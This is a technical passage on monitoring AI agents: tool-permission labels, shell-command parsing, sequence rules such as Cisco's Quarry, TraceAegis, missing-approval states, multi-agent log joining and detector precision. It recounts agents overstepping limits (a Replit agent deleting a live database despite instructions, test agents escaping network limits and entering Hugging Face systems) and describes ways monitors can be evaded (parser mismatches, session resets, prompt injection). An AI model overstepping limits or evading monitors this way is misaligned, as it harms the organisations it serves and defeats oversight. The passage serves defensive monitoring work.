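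*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) shows how a program that runs agents can use such a label. The runtime keeps its own read-only flag for every tool, and its read-only mode denies any tool without the flag. A harmless tool is blocked if someone forgets to flag it, but a tool that changes data gets past this check if someone flags it by mistake. Agentao also has rules that examine a call's arguments, but they only cover cases someone has written a rule for.

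An organisation can measure the accuracy of hints on its own servers by calling each tool in a test environment and looking for changes. It should try every option of every tool, because a tool that only reads by default may write when one argument changes.

### A classifier that never reads the arguments

A language model, rather than the developer, can assign the labels. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested a model that reads each tool's name, description and input schema once and then stores the tool's labels. It never reads the arguments of a call. The labels describe the type of action (such as read, delete, send or spend), the sensitivity of the data, and whether the action affects anyone or anything outside the user's environment. A tool can have several action types.

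Three people labelled 120 tools from the same information, and Yan compared the model's labels with theirs. On the 100 tools not used to refine its instructions, the model got the main action right for 90% and the exact set of action types right for 69%. Matching keywords in names and descriptions got the main action right for 78.3% of all 120 tools and the exact set for 43.3%. The test set was chosen to include ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so a typical collection might be easier to label.

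Yan also simulated a user who forbids one type of action. With the classifier's labels, the rule missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of the tools it should have allowed. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut the first figure to 11% but raised the second to 7%. The classifier's confidence predicted its errors poorly. When the model labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different action types on different runs, yet only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold. Yan concludes that the classifier isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

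### What people did with the categories

Accurate labels protect users only if the rules built on them stop the right actions. In August 2026, Yan recruited people who didn't work in software to supervise a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and purchases. The analysis covers 113 of them. Seven of the agent's 18 attempted actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

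One group of participants approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. Participants in the third group set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. Yan had checked the category of every action by hand, so classification errors did not affect the results.

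| | Approved every action | Automatic review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions approved when the participant saw a prompt | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group with its own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After adjustment, its blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group that approved everything (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than that of the group with automatic review. Only the first difference remained reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

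Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they made most decisions when the agent was about to act. They then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they were asked about. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules.

Coarse categories explain some of this. Spending, sending and deleting each contained both requested and unrequested actions, so they fail the sufficiency test. An "allow" rule for spending would let through the unrequested lounge pass, and a "never" rule would block the airport ride the user wanted. But both private-information actions in this experiment were unrequested, and 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask" for that category. They didn't know in advance which actions their rule would apply to. A designer who improves the categories should therefore also expect to help users choose rules, perhaps by showing a few actions each rule would affect.

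The simulation involved no real money or data. Yan also added participants to the third group after the initial random assignment, although the original sample gave a similar result.

### Giving each parameter a role

A payment to the right person and a payment to a thief have the same tool label, and usually the same category in a user's rules. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, keep the tool label but add information about each parameter. A reviewed list, which the developer of an outside tool can't alter, gives every tool an effect such as READ, COMMUNICATION, FINANCIAL or DELETE. It also identifies the parameters that an attacker would want to change. For each task, a language model that sees only the user's request and the trusted tool definitions then assigns the parameters one of three roles:

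- A **sensitive** parameter must have an exact value taken from the user's request or from a trusted record.
- A **derived** parameter must have a value that a named tool returned earlier in the session, in a named field.
- A **free** parameter can have any value the agent chooses.

If a user asks the agent to pay $100 to a company called BillPay, both the recipient and the amount are sensitive. The permission covers one payment. A call that pays $100 to Mallory has the right tool, effect and amount, but the recipient doesn't match, so the monitor blocks it. The monitor doesn't need a language model for this check when the call is made.

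Li and colleagues tested how much the argument checks contribute by removing them and leaving the rest of the system in place. On a benchmark that mixes planted instructions with poisoned memory, attack success rose from 5.1% to 24.0%, compared with 45.4% for an undefended agent. So the other controls stopped nearly half of the attacks that would have succeeded, and the argument checks stopped most of the rest. The share of tasks completed under attack hardly changed, at 44.3% with the checks and 45.0% without.

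Another of their experiments makes tool labels look worse than they probably are. Permissions that named only the tool admitted about 89% of 285 unauthorised proposals. But the researchers had added calls at the wrong stage of a task and repeats of calls the agent had already used up, and tool-only permissions can't stop either kind. Checks on the stage and the number of uses stopped 113 proposals each. Of the other 59, tool-only permissions stopped 31 and admitted 28. Checking where the values came from stopped another 23.

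The remaining five came from a task in which the user's request said the attacker's account belonged to a "new landlord". Because the value came from the user, a check on its source would not reject it.

Parameter roles suit a tool like send_money because its parameters have separate meanings. A shell tool may have only one parameter that matters, the command. Marking it as free lets the agent run anything, while marking it as sensitive means the user has to supply the exact command, which defeats the purpose of having an agent.

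### Why general-purpose tools defeat fixed labels

The effect of a general-purpose tool depends almost entirely on its arguments. The shell is the clearest example, because an agent can use it to list a folder, run tests, delete a project or send a file to another computer. Web clients and database query tools are also general-purpose. Under almost any policy worth enforcing, a single label for such a tool covers both permitted and forbidden actions.

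In July 2025, for example, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, an online development platform. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted data from the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. According to the agent's own account, which Lemkin published, it had run a database command without permission.

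SEAgent's scheme would label a tool for running commands EXECUTE, whether the command runs a test or empties a database. To recognise the deletion in advance, a monitor would have needed to detect both what the command does to existing data and that it would reach the live database, not a test copy. The target database is often specified in a configuration file rather than in the command. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, which limits the damage even when a monitor mislabels a command.

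### Parsing shell commands

A monitor can try to infer what a shell call does from its text. A rule-based parser typically splits the text into commands, identifies the program and options in each, looks for file paths, and applies rules to the result. For example, "git diff" shows changes to a project without making any, so a rule can label it as inspection.

Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, built such a parser to compare coding agents, not to protect against them. They applied it to 143,209 recorded runs. It assigns each call one of ten main operations:

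- exploring the project
- searching it
- reading a file
- changing a file
- running tests
- inspecting changes
- building or installing packages
- other operations
- no operation on the project
- unknown

Separate fields record the role of the target file, whether a change creates, edits or deletes, and how the agent read a file.

Badertdinov and Golubev checked the parser's labels for 500 calls against those of six language models, counting a label as settled when at least five models agreed. The parser matched the settled label for the main operation in 82.4% of cases, but for the type of change in only 68.8%. A rule against deletion depends on the type of change, so a security team couldn't reuse this parser without changes. The sample included extra examples of rare operations, so these figures may not hold for everyday calls. The six models might also misread some calls in the same way.

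Badertdinov and Golubev left "unknown" calls out when they calculated how often agents read, edited and tested. That is sensible for comparing working habits, but an attacker can easily get past a security monitor that ignores unknown calls.

Agents increasingly write small programs inside their shell calls, which makes parsing harder. With a simple shell-based setup, GPT-5.4 made 55.1% of its recognised edits through inline Python scripts, and GPT-5.6 Sol made 72.1% that way. The newer model also used about half as many calls per task (12.8, down from 24.4). A parser may recognise common Python code for writing a file, but a script can build the file's name as it runs or fetch further instructions from the network. By Rice's theorem, no general method can determine from a program's text what it will do, so a parser has to label some scripts "unknown" or guess.

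The choice of agent program, which designers can control, has a large effect on how models edit files. Claude Opus 4.7 made 37.0% of its recognised edits through a dedicated editing tool in the simple setup and 92.4% in Claude Code, which offers more such tools. A call to an editing tool gives the monitor the file path and the new text in separate fields. The effect was smaller for GPT-5.5, which made 69.0% of its edits through Python in the simple setup and still made 54.6% that way in OpenAI's Codex.

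### When a "read-only" label is wrong

Parsing mistakes are most serious when they let a call skip approval. Claude Code can run a shell command without the user's approval if a check classifies it as read-only. The public vulnerability record CVE-2025-64755 describes a parsing error that let a command pass this check and write to files. Another record, CVE-2025-66032, describes parsing errors that let an attacker run arbitrary code. Anthropic fixed these errors in later versions.

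The check and the shell each interpret the same text, and an attacker looks for text they interpret differently. Fixing one difference leaves any others in place. A monitor shouldn't rely on the read-only label alone when it can enforce read-only access. A database account without write permission, or a folder mounted as read-only, still prevents changes if the parser makes a mistake. But neither stops the agent from reading confidential data and sending it elsewhere.

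### How well people and models agree on labels

A designer who wants to measure a classifier needs correct labels to compare it with, and people don't always agree on them. Researchers often report agreement as kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

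In *ToolCompass*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report figures for labelling both tools and individual calls. They wanted to train agents to explore unfamiliar tools efficiently, so none of their labels is a judgment about safety. They sorted tools into functional classes such as "delete", "send" and "transfer". Agreement between three annotators (kappa) was 0.86 on 463 tools from one collection and 0.83 on a sample of 200 from another.

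The annotators classified each tool call as direct progress on the task, a useful experiment, or an unproductive experiment. They agreed on 82% of 200 calls, with a kappa of 0.73, which implies that chance agreement was about 33%. A model judge matched the final labels on 86% of the calls.

The lower agreement on calls is understandable, because the annotators had to consider the task and everything the agent had already tried. Deciding whether a call is authorised needs similar context, but deciding whether it deletes a file should be easier, so 0.73 is only a rough guide to what a security team can expect.

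How closely a model's labels match human ones also depends on the attribute. In a test with 80 tools, Ji and colleagues found a kappa of 1.00 for the object of an operation, 0.89 for the action and 0.77 for sensitivity. For example, people rated the sensitivity of a tool that opens web pages as MODERATE because it could lead to a phishing site, while the model rated it LOW. SEAgent uses sensitivity to tell a payment from a message, so this distinction depends on the least reliable of the five labels.

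Written rules can help with borderline cases. Fang and colleagues instructed their labelling model to use the "transfer" class whenever money or assets move, even if the tool's name contains "create" or "record". A security team can write similar rules and have two people label the same sample of calls. If the two people often disagree about a type, the team should clarify that type's definition before assuming the classifier is wrong.

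### Worst-case labels or a label for each call

A designer can label a general-purpose tool by the most harmful thing it can do. Every shell call then counts as potentially destructive and needs approval. Labeling each call by its arguments instead avoids most of the needless approval requests but lets some harmful calls through.

In an invented example, an agent makes 1,000 shell calls, 50 of which should not run. A classifier that reads each call flags 90% of those 50 and wrongly flags 4% of the others. Reviewers approve 40% of the harmful calls they see, which is close to the 40.3% in Yan's first group.

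| | Worst-case label | Label for each call |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts | 1,000 | 83 |
| Needless prompts | 950 | 38 |
| Harmful calls that run without a prompt | 0 | 5 |
| Harmful calls that reviewers approve | 20 | 18 |
| Harmful calls that run in total | 20 | 23 |

The worst-case label prevents only three more harmful calls than the classifier does, and it requires 917 more prompts. If so many prompts made reviewers careless and they approved 60% of the harmful calls, 30 would run, more than with the classifier. Under these assumptions, reading the arguments is worthwhile.

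The 90% figure describes ordinary harmful calls, but an attacker who knows how the classifier works can write a command that it misses every time. A monitor can reduce this risk by starting from the worst-case label and lowering it only for commands that it fully recognises as harmless. Unknown commands and inline scripts then keep the worst-case label. The designer still has to test the list of harmless commands for errors, because Claude Code's read-only check had errors of this kind.

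The acceptable number of misses also depends on whether anyone can undo the action. If an agent overwrites a file in a project with a full version history, someone can restore it, so a label for each call is usually good enough. Deleting a live database or sending money is hard to undo, so a general-purpose tool shouldn't have the credentials to do either. The agent can use a dedicated tool for such actions, with its own approval step and separate parameters that a monitor can check. If frequent harmless operations also get dedicated tools, fewer calls go through the shell, and reviewers have more time for each remaining shell call.

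## Catching harms spread over several events or missing from the log

A monitor can label every event correctly and still miss a harm that no single event contains. An agent can leak a file through two steps that are each permitted. It can skip a required approval, which leaves no event to label. Several agents can split a harmful job so that each one's log looks ordinary. To catch these harms, a monitor needs a memory of earlier events, a list of events that should occur, and identifiers that link logs.

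### A private file read and then emailed

A company lets its recruitment agent read the salary file to draft job offers and email people outside the company to contact applicants. In one session, the agent reads the salary file and, three steps later, emails an outside address. The labels "read, confidential" and "share, external" are both correct. A monitor that judges each event separately has to allow both, because blocking either would stop the agent from doing its job.

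A stateful rule can catch the pair because it carries information from one event to the next. Cisco, the network equipment company, has published Project Quarry, a language for writing such rules. Townsend (2026) writes in *Cisco Open Sources Quarry to Catch AI Agent Attacks* that Quarry targets attacks that appear only when several harmless-looking actions follow one another. Goodtech's *Cisco publie Quarry en open source pour surveiller les agents d'IA* gives an example in which Quarry raises an alarm if an agent reads a file of secrets and then makes an outside request within four steps.

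Quarry compiles its rules into finite automata. A finite automaton has a fixed set of states and moves between them as events arrive. For the four-step rule, it could work like this:

1. The automaton stays idle until the agent reads a secret.
2. The read starts a countdown of four steps. If the agent reads another secret, the countdown starts again.
3. An outside request during the countdown raises an alarm.
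4. If the countdown ends without one, the automaton becomes idle again.

A similar rule for emails would catch the recruitment agent but would miss an agent that took four unrelated steps before sending the email. A longer window catches more attacks but also flags more coincidences. If 10% of an agent's ordinary steps are outside requests, and they occur independently, the chance of at least one in the w steps after a read is 1 − 0.9ʷ. That is 34% for a window of four steps and 88% for a window of 20.

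The rule needs a session identifier, the order of the events, the file's path or sensitivity, and the destination of the request. Quarry can use much more than this. It receives messages, tool calls and results in order, and its rules can search their text, including for commands disguised in Base64 (a common way of encoding data as plain characters). It can also use classifiers and language models to check whether an instruction looks suspicious.

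An alarm from such a rule doesn't prove that the email contained salaries, because the agent may only have invited an applicant to an interview. Finding out requires tracking the data from the file to the email. Quarry makes the alarm easier to check. According to Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-агент выполнял разрешённые команды, а в итоге проник в чужую инфраструктуру*, it returns the operations and pieces of text that triggered the match, and it leaves blocking to other software.

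Antipov also describes an incident in July 2026 involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AI agents under test got around limits on their internet access, found exposed credentials and entered Hugging Face's production systems. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days. Investigators later reconstructed about 17,600 actions, most of which looked ordinary. If the actions were evenly spaced, they came about 12 seconds apart, so a four-step window would have covered less than a minute. Detecting an attack like this requires rules that cover a longer period, such as one that keeps a record for the rest of the session that the agent has read a credential.

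Cisco used the published timeline to work out where Quarry might have detected the intrusion, but has not tested it on the real logs. Agent Security Index's *Agent runtime security & posture* reports that Cisco released Quarry on 28 October 2026 and says it already runs in the company's AI Defense product. Its use there is evidence that the engine works in practice, but does not show how many attacks its rules catch.

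### Learning the usual order of steps

Someone has to think of a dangerous sequence before writing a rule for it. A monitor can instead learn what an agent normally does and flag departures from it. In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) built such a system and tested it on an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. The agent fetches a list of symptom keywords, uses a second tool to find which departments suit the patient, and then fetches a checklist from each one.

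The order of steps in this job is only partly fixed. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress may need both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent can fetch either checklist first. TraceAegis therefore assigns each tool a level. It starts from the tool's earliest position in any normal session and adjusts the levels until they are consistent with all the sessions. The keyword tool is at the top, the recommendation tool is below it, and the departments share the next level because their order can vary.

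TraceAegis then splits each session into units that go down the levels one tool at a time, such as keywords, then recommendation, then orthopaedics. This greatly reduces what it has to learn. With 18 departments, there are 4,896 possible sequences of visits to three different ones, but 18 units are enough to describe them all.

The levels don't show whether the department suits the patient, so a language model also derives conditions from the normal sessions. If the agent sent a patient with knee pain to orthopaedics in one session and a patient with arm pain there in another, the combined condition accepts either symptom. TraceAegis checks a new session's units against the known ones, then checks their conditions, and flags the session if either check fails. An agent that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department follows a familiar order but fails the condition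 check.

The system works from gateway records and needs no prompts or written reasoning. It learns the levels from the names of the tools and their order within a session. For the conditions, it also needs the inputs and outputs of each call. A log with only four verbs would be useless here, because it would label every clinic tool "read".

Liu and colleagues tested the clinic agent and a second agent that submits purchasing requests. For each, they collected 1,300 normal sessions and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal sessions contained an unfamiliar sequence, and the rest had a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as a service request sent to the equipment division. Using the language model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis caught 289 of the 300 abnormal clinic sessions and 280 of the 300 abnormal purchasing sessions. The same model without the learned profile caught 233 and 227.

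In the purchasing test, TraceAegis caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences and missed 20 of the 150 familiar ones. In an exercise at a technology company, it detected 132 of 140 attacks on the usual workflow of an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. One attack reversed the last two stages, making the agent write its report before checking the code's behaviour.

The method suits these agents because they follow nearly fixed procedures. A coding agent can read files, run tests and make edits in almost any order, so most of its tools would probably be at the same level and the order check would rule out very little. A learned profile could also miss the salary file leak. If the recruitment agent regularly reads that file and then emails applicants, the sequence is normal, and only a condition on the email's recipient or contents could reveal the leak.

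### Screening all sessions and examining a few

Some harms depend on quantity rather than order. *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an inventory agent whose user asks to see 100 items at a time. The agent calls the same tool repeatedly, starting further down the list each time, until it has retrieved the entire catalogue. No call causes an error or breaks an explicit policy. The user may have a good reason to want the catalogue, or may be copying it for a competitor.

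Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, which was in private preview in September 2026, aims to find sessions like this. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers. Statistical and small machine-learning models first screen all traffic for unusual sessions. A reasoning model then reviews the flagged sessions and explains its verdict. The third layer examines individual tool calls and the history of their parameters.

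Detecting the inventory case requires a session identifier, the tool's name and a count of its calls. The starting position in each call would show whether the agent was working through the catalogue or repeating one failed request. Google's service requires more data than this, because the agent must produce OpenTelemetry logs and traces that include the contents of prompts and responses. OpenTelemetry's conventions leave those contents out by default, so an organisation has to accept the privacy risk and storage cost of recording them before it can use the service.

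The reasoning model analyses only sessions that the first layer flags. A leak that takes one file read and one email may be statistically ordinary, and then the model never examines it. Google also analyses sessions after the actions have happened, to avoid slowing the agent down, so the service can alert a security team to a stolen file but can't stop the email from being sent. Google Cloud's documentation gives no accuracy figures.

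### An approval that never appears

A stateful rule can also check for a missing step, for example by raising an alarm when an agent makes a payment with no earlier approval in the log. But the approval may have happened somewhere the monitor doesn't record, as in Ferrando's incident-response experiment.

In September 2026, Brömme proposed a way to distinguish a missing record from a missing event. The organisation first writes down each expected event's type, who must perform it, what it applies to, what triggers it, its place in the order, its deadline, how many times it must occur, which sources must record it, and the policy version. For a payment, the expected event might be one approval by a manager, after the request and before the transfer, recorded by the finance system. Each recorded event needs comparable fields, including its type, actor, object, time or sequence number, and source.

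The monitor then checks whether a record matches the expectation and, separately, whether the required recording paths were working. The two results put each due event in one of four states. The table shows these states for a required approval.

| State | Evidence about the approval |
|---|---|
| Observed | A valid record matches the payment, the manager and the required order |
| Unobserved | No record matches, although all required sources were working |
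| Violated | Reliable records establish the opposite, such as a refusal |
| Unknown | A required source was down, or the monitor can't connect a record to this payment |

"Unobserved" means that the approval should have left a record and didn't. The manager may still have given it by telephone. To assign this state, the monitor needs evidence about its own sources, such as a regular signal that the finance system's log is still running. Without such evidence, the state is "Unknown".

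Brömme also defines a match ratio. If D is the number of mandatory events that are due and M the number of those that are Observed, then

C = M / D.

In an invented process with ten due events, seven are Observed, one is Unobserved, one is Violated and one is Unknown. The ratio of Observed events to due events is 7/10 = 0.7. The monitor reports the other three events separately because the ratio would also be 0.7 if all three were refusals, or if the log had been down for all three. Events that are not yet due don't count, so an agent isn't penalized for a final check it hasn't had time to make. If no events are due, the ratio doesn't apply.

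In Brömme's main example, an agent reads an outside document that appears to contain an instruction to bypass approval. The agent messages a second agent, and a privileged tool call follows. The approval system was recording properly and the monitor finds no approval, so the approval is Unobserved. If the policy also requires recorded approval before the call, the ordering rule is Violated. Even then, the order of events doesn't prove that the document caused the call.

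Sources can also disagree. An agent may report that a tool call failed, while the gateway logged sending the call and the outside service logged receiving it. If the policy accepts the gateway and service records as sufficient evidence, the call's state is Observed, and the monitor reports the conflict separately. Without a rule for settling the disagreement, the state normally remains Unknown.

Brömme's paper is conceptual and reports no detection results, so it doesn't show how often a real monitor would have to return Unknown. If that happened for half of all approvals, the states would be accurate but of little help to a reviewer. A monitor that blocks actions also needs a policy for Unknown. It could reasonably hold a payment until someone confirms the approval, but holding every routine file read would make the agent unusable. An attacker who can interrupt a log could exploit a policy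 that lets Unknown cases through, so an unexplained gap in the records should raise its own alarm.

Records that arrive late can also lead to wrong verdicts. If an approval given at 10:00 reaches the monitor at 10:03, a payment made at 10:01 may at first look unapproved. The monitor can correct this verdict if it stores both the time of each event and the time its record arrived. Brömme's design also keeps the earlier verdict, so an investigator can later establish what evidence was available when the payment went through.

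### Work divided among agents

The recruitment agent could also leak the salary file without sending any email itself. It reads the file, copies some figures into a message and asks a separate mail agent to send them. The recruitment agent's log then contains a read and an internal message, while the mail agent's log contains an internal message and an outside email. A rule that flags a file read followed by an outside email would catch the leak only if it checked the two logs together.

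Joining the logs requires three identifiers on each event.

| Identifier | What it establishes | What an analyst loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Session or task | Which events belong to the same job | The connection between the read and the email |
| Agent | Which running agent took each step | The difference between two copies of the same agent |
| Delegation | Which agent passed on the work, and for whom | Whether the person behind the request had the authority to make it |

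Matching log entries by time is a poor substitute for matching them by a shared task identifier. In a busy company, the mail agent might send 12 outside emails in the ten minutes after the recruitment agent reads the salary file. If at most one is related to that read, a rule that joins the logs by time will raise at least 11 false alarms. A narrower time window would reduce them but would miss an email delayed in a queue.

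The delegation identifier matters because the mail agent may have broader permissions than the agent that gives it work. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks the authority to do something gets the program to do it with the program's own authority. In the mail agent's log, the leak looks like an authorised agent making a permitted call, but the call's success doesn't show that anyone had the authority to request it. Brömme would check the call against a rule that covers the agent, the person or agent it is acting for, the tool, the data, the time and, where relevant, the purpose.

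A shared task identifier isn't always precise enough. If one task splits into two parallel payments, approval of the first should not count as approval of the second. Brömme's design keeps parallel branches separate until an explicit step joins them, so each branch needs its own identifier as well as a link to the task it came from.

The agent runtime or the gateway should assign these identifiers. If agents can choose their own, a hijacked agent can start a new session after reading the salary file, which resets the stateful rule to its idle state. Even without a hijacking, an agent can save a salary in its memory today and email it in a later session tomorrow, so the monitor has to connect the two sessions through the memory entry.

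Some products provide part of what monitors need to catch these harms. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* reports that Google now gives each agent its own identity. The identity helps establish which agent acted, but a separate record must show on whose behalf. Google's anomaly detector looks for abuse of delegated authority, but it covers only agents that run on Google's Agent Runtime and use its Python development kit. If one of those agents passes work to another vendor's agent, the company using them will probably have to join the two agents' logs itself.

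### Whether sequence rules cause too many false alarms

A monitor that looks for suspicious sequences of events can raise many false alarms if it runs many rules at once. If 40 rules each flag 0.5% of harmless sessions, independently of one another, together they flag about 18%. Requiring a sequence does not itself add alarms, because a rule that requires a confidential read followed by an outside email can never flag more sessions than a rule that flags every outside email.

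The security company Sophos examined a week of blocking alerts from its software on customers' Windows computers and found that AI agents had triggered behavioural rules during legitimate work, such as writing code, installing packages or trying another approach after a failure. Some of this activity looked like the work of an intruder. These were existing rules for computers in general, so the results don't give a false-alarm rate for sequence rules written for agents, but a team should expect false alarms from those rules too.

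TraceAegis gives actual counts. Together, the precision, recall and accuracy that Liu and colleagues report imply that each test included about 300 normal sessions. The table compares two language models with and without the learned profile. GPT-OSS-120B is an open-weight model from OpenAI.

| Model and agent | Abnormal sessions caught, model alone | With TraceAegis | Normal sessions flagged, model alone | With TraceAegis |
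|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, clinic | 233 | 289 | 15 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3, purchasing | 227 | 280 | 12 | 21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, clinic | 233 | 291 | 6 | 23 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, purchasing | 147 | 280 | 7 | 18 |

Across the five models tested on the two agents, false alarms rose in five of the ten combinations, fell in four and stayed the same in one. The largest increase, from 2 to 65, was with the smaller model Gemma-3-27B on purchasing. The objection is therefore partly right, although detection improved in every case.

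How the monitor represents a sequence strongly affects how many false alarms it raises. When Liu and colleagues removed the levels from the DeepSeek-V3 version for the clinic, so that it no longer split sessions into units, it flagged 146 of the 300 normal sessions instead of 10. Without the conditions on inputs and outputs, it flagged 31. Looser matching probably also reduces false alarms. TraceAegis accepts a condition if at least one item is similar in meaning, so a patient's report of "chest discomfort" still matches a condition that mentions chest pain. But an attacker could exploit this rule to hide a wrong value beside a correct one.

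Even the best of these rates would be too high for people to review the alarms directly in most deployments. If one session in a thousand were harmful, DeepSeek-V3 with TraceAegis would raise about 35 false alarms for every real one at the clinic and about 75 in purchasing.

A second check can remove many false alarms, which is why Google uses layers. For example, if 10 of 10,000 sessions were harmful, and a first layer flagged 90% of those and 5% of the rest, it would catch nine harmful sessions and raise about 500 false alarms. If a second layer then upheld 90% of the correct flags and 10% of the false ones, the system would catch about eight harmful sessions and raise about 50 false alarms. It would miss about one more harmful session than the first layer alone, and a language model would have to read about 500 sessions.

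Teams can measure a new rule's false alarms before relying on it. Quarry can run on saved logs, and Cisco recommends reviewing AI-written rules before using them for blocking. Google is working on letting customers write their own detectors and try them on past traffic. If a rule flags 30 of last month's harmless sessions, it will probably flag about as many next month, as long as the agent's tools and tasks stay the same.

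## Measuring what missing detail costs a detector

To find out whether a missing field causes a detector's misses and false alarms, a designer can run the same kind of detector on the same sessions with and without the field. Counting the errors alone shows only how often the detector is wrong. Researchers have started to run these comparisons for tool names and for the text of calls, and their results show that a careless test can miss most of the drop in performance.

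### Comparing records of the same sessions

The comparison needs sessions recorded in full, so that the designer can remove detail in stages. The first version of each session contains the tool names, arguments and results. The second omits the results, the third also omits the arguments, and the fourth replaces each tool name with an event type. The sessions, their labels and the design of the detector stay the same throughout. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang et al., 2026) uses this approach to compare records from the agent program, records from the kernel, and both together.

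The designer should retrain the detector for each version. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a detector for agents that cheat on their tasks. Its AUROC was 0.947 on full sessions and fell to 0.621 when the researchers cut the sessions down to tool calls and terminal output. But a different monitor scored 0.917 on sessions cut in the same way, so the short record still held much of the evidence. The first detector had relied heavily on the agent's written reasoning, which the cut removed. Testing only that detector would have greatly overstated how much evidence was lost.

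Training and test sessions should also come from different tasks, because a detector can otherwise learn to recognise the task instead of the attack. The test set should include harmless sessions that look like attacks. *AgentDrift* (2026), a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic sessions, includes two kinds. In some, the agent reads a planted instruction, refuses it and finishes the original task. In others, nobody attacks the agent, but its legitimate work resembles an attack. A designer who has already built twins for the pair comparison can use those twins too.

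The last step is to convert the results into precision at an attack rate that the deployment might really have.

### What text added in Zavrak's tests

Zavrak's study of tool-call traffic follows much of this procedure. Its main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches, with 34 tools in all. Eight language models produced the 605 benign sessions, but all 3,797 attacked sessions came from one model, glm-4-flash. The attacker changed both the arguments and the results of calls in 82% of the attacks, only the results in 11%, and only the arguments in 7%.

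The short version of each call contained the tool's name, the length of the response and a hash of the arguments, reduced to a number below 10,000. Similar arguments usually get unrelated hashes, so this number helps only when identical arguments recur. The text version contained two sentence embeddings per call, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. One was based on the first 512 characters of the arguments and the other on the first 512 characters of the response. The text version had no separate field for the tool's name, so the comparison replaces one set of fields with another rather than only adding text.

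The detector was a graph attention network, a neural network that passes information between linked calls. Zavrak used 70% of the tasks for training, 10% to decide when to stop training, and 20% for testing, and repeated this with three different divisions. For comparison, Zavrak also ran the detector on sessions divided at random, so that one task could appear in both training and testing. The table gives the detector's AUROC.

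| Fields | Different tasks in training and testing | Sessions divided at random |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name, argument hash, response length | 0.640 | 0.898 |
| Text of arguments and responses | 0.891 | 0.992 |
| Gain from text | 0.251 | 0.094 |

The random division inflates both versions' results, but the short version's much more. Each task uses its own small set of tools, so tool names identify the task, and the detector can learn in training which tasks mostly had attacked sessions. This doesn't help with a task it has never encountered. Under the random division, leaving out the text appears to reduce performance by 0.094, less than half the 0.251 measured with separate tasks.

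The 0.640 is uncertain because each test set has only 16 tasks, and a few unusual ones can change the result a lot. Zavrak reports the same average for a second graph network, GraphSAGE, with a standard deviation of 0.106 across the three divisions. The text figure for GraphSAGE, 0.917, varied much less.

Two simpler detectors, XGBoost and random forest, did even better with text. Both combine many decision trees, and they scored 0.975 and 0.974 on averages and maximums of the embeddings. Zavrak gives no matching result for decision trees on the short version, so the difference between 0.975 and 0.640 reflects both the text and the change of detector. On ATBench, whose sessions are typically two or three calls long, the same two methods scored only 0.758 and 0.784.

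Text also helped much less with some attacks than with others. In one of the three divisions, GraphSAGE caught 87% of the attacks that changed both arguments and results, 82% of those that changed only results, and 37% (21 of 57) of those that changed only arguments. Replacing one file path or identifier with another barely changes an embedding. The stolen sales memo is this kind of attack, because only the recipient's address differs from an ordinary share. So a monitor can have all the text and still miss the attack if its detector keeps only the text's general meaning.

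### From error rates to precision

Precision is the share of sessions flagged correctly, divided by the share flagged at all. If 2% of sessions contain an attack, and the detector flags 80% of those and 20% of the rest, precision is

0.016 / (0.016 + 0.196) ≈ 0.075.

Dividing the false alerts by the true ones gives the same result in a form that is easier to use. With b as the attack rate, and TPR and FPR as the true- and false-positive rates,

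false alerts per true alert = ((1 − b) / b) × (FPR / TPR).

Here the ratio of false alerts to correct ones is 49 × 0.25, or about 12. The 49 is the number of harmless sessions per attack, which depends only on the deployment. The 0.25 is the share of harmless sessions flagged divided by the share of attacks caught, which depends only on the detector. For at least half the alerts to be correct, the ratio must be at most 1, so a detector that catches 80% of attacks can flag at most 0.80/49, or 1.6%, of harmless sessions.

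Converting error rates to precision can change which detector looks best. On RAS-Eval, random forest has a higher F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) than XGBoost, at 0.972 against 0.958. Random forest caught 96.6% of attacks and flagged 19.1% of benign sessions, while XGBoost caught 92.7% and flagged 7.1%. Benign sessions make up only 14% of that dataset, so false alarms hardly affect the F1 score. At a 2% attack rate, the same error rates would give a precision of about 9% for random forest and 21% for XGBoost, although their AUROCs are almost equal.

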